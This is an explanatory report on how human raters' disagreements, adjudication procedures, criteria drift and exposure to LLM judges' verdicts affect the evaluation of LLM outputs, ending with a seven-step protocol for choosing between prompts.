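Some differences remained after the discussion. One researcher had marked 139 responses as inappropriate agreement and another 110, and the three still disagreed on 28 of the 297 responses that all of them had labelled yes or no. The LLM judge matched the majority label on 93% of the unanimous responses but on only 79% of the split ones. A team that saw only the majority labels would not know which of the judge's errors were on responses that had split the researchers.

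A fair test of discussed labels needs at least two groups that talk separately. *EditScore* (2025), on rating edited images, found that pairs of annotators who had discussed the images agreed with other pairs on the rankings more often than individuals agreed with each other. The pairs could not influence one another, so this is evidence that their labels were more repeatable. But averaging the rankings of two people who never spoke would also have helped, so it is hard to say how much the discussion added. One pair's rankings also matched the majority of all annotations over 97% of the time, although that majority seems to include the pair's own rankings.

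Raters can also agree because they share a background. Ariel and Laban wrote their rubric together and then did the main scoring themselves. They say two such people agree highly "almost by construction", so they recruited two outside raters to score 191 of the responses.

### Whose judgement the ruling reflects

A confident or senior colleague may win most of the arguments, and the "consensus" is then mostly that person's opinion. None of these studies reports who gave way. A team can find out by keeping each rater's first verdicts and counting how often they prevailed. If one rater won 18 of 20 disputes, the other two may have had little influence on the consensus.

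When a senior expert settles disputes, the score depends by design on one person's judgment. Suppose the raters dispute 20 of the 100 answers from each of two prompts. If the expert passes 12 of the disputed answers from one prompt and eight from the other, the gap between the prompts moves by four points, which may be more than the difference the team is trying to measure. This is fine if the expert is right, but another expert may disagree.

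Nakamura and colleagues asked subject specialists to label 20 texts from each of two studies. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the language models had mostly labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that had divided the models. The sample is small, but it suggests that a different specialist could have reversed about four in ten of the rulings on texts that divided the models.

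The adjudicator's field of expertise also affects the verdict. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately judged 834 passages that a person or an LLM judge had flagged as possibly wrong. The two groups disagreed on about 27% of them. Cases where only the medical experts found an error were about twice as common as cases where only the fact-checkers did.

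The medical experts also disagreed among themselves. Two of them ruled on each of 114 sections and agreed on 81%, but nearly all of these were sections both considered wrong. Only two sections were cleared by both experts, while 22 were cleared by just one. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat an adjudicator's ruling as one more view of the text, not as the final truth.

### Adjudicators who have already seen a verdict

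*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, that people had labelled for hallucination, meaning content the original article does not support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged each summary, and had to give a reason and quote the unsupported words. When the original label and the two models' judgments did not all agree, two of the researchers decided which was correct. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

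Both adjudicators saw the original label, both models' reasons and the quoted words before ruling. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% when measured against the new labels.

The models may well have found real mistakes, and the adjudicators didn't accept every model verdict. But in the QAGS-C cases where only one model had dissented, they accepted all seven verdicts that a summary contained a hallucination and none of the 13 verdicts that it did not. An adjudicator can check a quoted error, but there is nothing comparable to quote when a summary has no error. Atasoy and colleagues think that the reasons and quotations may have influenced the rulings. Measuring any such influence would have required a second group that ruled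 on the same cases unaided.

The tie-break increased the models' influence. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, Atasoy and colleagues took a vote of five: the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label won. In those cases the models' votes helped decide the labels used to score them, although Atasoy and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were.

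The choice of cases also favoured the models. If both models repeated a mistake in the original label, nobody looked at the summary again because all three labels matched. A support team would introduce a similar bias if it reviewed only the failed answers of its favourite prompt, since that review could only raise the prompt's score.

Cecil and Freedman used a better order, in which adjudicators judged each section themselves before reading the comments from the annotators and the LLM judge. The adjudicators could still change their verdicts, but their first ones were already on record.

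Seeing which prompt produced an answer could influence an adjudicator in the same way. Someone who spent a week working on the twelfth prompt will probably be more willing to accept its borderline answers. The worry is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it by comparing rulings made with and without the prompts' names.

### What happens when a team drops contested items

In the worked example, dropping the contested questions turned a disagreement about the winner into a tie, because the prompts differed only on those questions. Nakamura and colleagues provide evidence that this is common. For each of their 14 studies, they wrote 64 versions of the prompt by including or leaving out six components, such as the classification rules, and ran them on seven models.

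For six of the seven models, the prompt versions disagreed significantly more about texts that had also divided the human coders. With GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies where people agreed most, two randomly chosen versions produced different labels for about 4% of the texts on which the coders were unanimous and about 17% of the texts on which they were split. A team that removed the split texts would therefore lose many of the texts that could distinguish the prompts. These prompts were used to label texts, not to write answers, and some of the differences between them may reflect instability rather than quality. But if the differences are real, they are easier to find in the contested texts.

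Kraus and Kroll did the opposite of dropping contested items when they helped a technology company choose between two filters for controversial questions. The filters disagreed on 1,011 of 7,795 questions. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of these and asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the product's users, whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. The raters agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.21, but their average answers leaned towards yes, so Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter filter. This was an efficient use of ratings, since questions on which both filters agree can't help to choose between them. (All 50 questions were ones that only the stricter filter had blocked. The study therefore couldn't show whether the other filter was right about the 23 that it alone had blocked.)

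Raters also make mistakes on items they agree about. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the first annotators agreed on about 77% of the sections that two or more of them had checked, but they agreed that there was an error in only six cases. An LLM judge then flagged 389 more sections that the annotators had not marked as wrong. The medical experts found errors in about 84% of all the sections they reviewed. Adjudicating only the disputes would have left many errors that the annotators had all missed.

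### When the criteria change partway

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues used the name "criteria drift" for the way raters change their criteria as they grade outputs. They watched nine people with coding experience grade a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most entries were proper nouns.

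One participant in a study by Shankar and colleagues twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. This keeps the scores comparable but records a judgement the rater no longer holds. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs people had seen. They suggest regrading earlier outputs after the criteria change.

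Drift affects the choice of prompt in the same way as a change of rater. Suppose the support team relaxes a criterion after rating eight of its 16 prompts, and five more answers in every 100 then pass. If all the prompts are equally good and noise gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points, one of the last eight will score highest about nine times out of ten.

Adjudication can cause drift. Suppose two raters settle a dispute by deciding that a link without an explanation is a fail. They apply this rule to the disputed answers, but they may both have passed other answers with bare links earlier, and those passes stand. If two prompts both produce bare links, the one whose links happened to cause disputes loses points and the other doesn't. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussion in their own labelling because people would pick up shared rules that were not in the written instructions.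 Any rule that comes out of a discussion needs to go into the rubric, and the raters need to apply it to every answer.

### Which disagreements to settle

The case for adjudicating is strongest for questions of fact that the team can look up, such as the current refund policy. But the right answer to a factual question may still be hard to find, as the disagreement between Cecil and Freedman's medical experts and their fact-checkers shows. A ruling on a fact is more useful if the adjudicator has to cite the source.

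Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, argue for keeping every rating where people's values differ, which fits Resnick and colleagues' advice to score against each rater separately. Which view prevails can also depend on whom the team recruits. In their earlier work on offensive comments, political Independents agreed with each other more than Republicans or Democrats did among themselves.

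Using very precise rules to force agreement can also backfire. Kraus and Kroll cite a University of California, Los Angeles, project that classified television violence. Its coders agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Kraus and Kroll recommend deciding by the type of content. They distinguish manifest content, which anyone can observe; patterns that a guide can define but that still leave some doubt; and judgements that draw on the rater's own beliefs and experience. These types might apply to the support team's rubric as follows.

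| Criterion | Likely reason for disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is under 150 words | Someone miscounted | Count by program |
| States the current refund policy | Someone is mistaken | Check the policy and correct the label |
| Tells the customer what to do next | The rubric is unclear | Rewrite the rubric and rate again |
| Sounds friendly | Raters like different things | Keep all ratings and average them |

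This only works if raters judge each criterion separately. Nobody can tell from a single overall "fail" whether the rater found a wrong refund period or a cold tone.

A company can also define tone in its house style, so that an editor can reasonably settle disagreements about it. The score then measures how well a prompt's outputs follow the style, not how much customers like them.

### A protocol for choosing a prompt

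The steps below combine the better practices from these studies. Some steps are better supported by evidence than others. No study has compared the whole sequence with a simpler one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

1. Test the rubric on answers outside the selection set, rewrite it where raters disagree, and then freeze it. There is some evidence for the rewriting. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement among the coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, though the coders were labelling texts they had seen before. Freezing the rubric rests on the arithmetic of drift. If a change becomes unavoidable, the raters should judge every prompt's answers again.

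2. Remove the prompts' names, shuffle the answers, and hide any LLM judge's verdict until the rater has recorded one. Ariel and Laban scored responses without knowing which model wrote them. The step rests mostly on reasoning, with suggestive support from Atasoy and colleagues' results.

3. Let each rater judge all the prompts' answers to a question. Riley and colleagues' simulations with translation systems support this directly.

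4. Save the first verdicts and calculate agreement from them before anyone talks, for each prompt as well as overall. This follows from what reliability means and needs no experiment.

5. Choose the adjudication procedure for each criterion before anyone adds up the scores. Otherwise the team could try several procedures and keep the one that favours its preferred prompt. Adjudicators should treat every prompt's disputed answers the same way and also check a random sample of the undisputed ones. Cecil and Freedman's results support the extra sample, and the rest is reasoning.

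6. Show which prompt wins under each rater, and under at least the mean and the majority vote. Ariel and Laban ran a similar check on 18 models by using the average, the lower and the higher of their two scores, and the order of the models stayed the same. Their models failed on anything from 0% to 38% of the test cases, so a stable order is less surprising there than it would be for two similar prompts. If the winner changes, the team should report a tie or decide openly whose preferences count.

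7. Compare the winner with the runner-up on new questions, with new raters. Hu and Tang's experiments support the new questions, and CALICO's two coders, whose labels the researchers deliberately left unmerged, show why the raters should be new as well. Ariel and Laban's outside raters provide an encouraging example. For the nine models with enough test cases, their ratings gave almost the same order as the authors' own (a rank correlation of 0.94).

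Shuffling the answers, saving the first verdicts and listing the winner for each rater take almost no time or money. Recruiting new raters takes the most, and a team may be tempted to skip it when the original panel agrees, but the panel may agree only because its raters share a taste.
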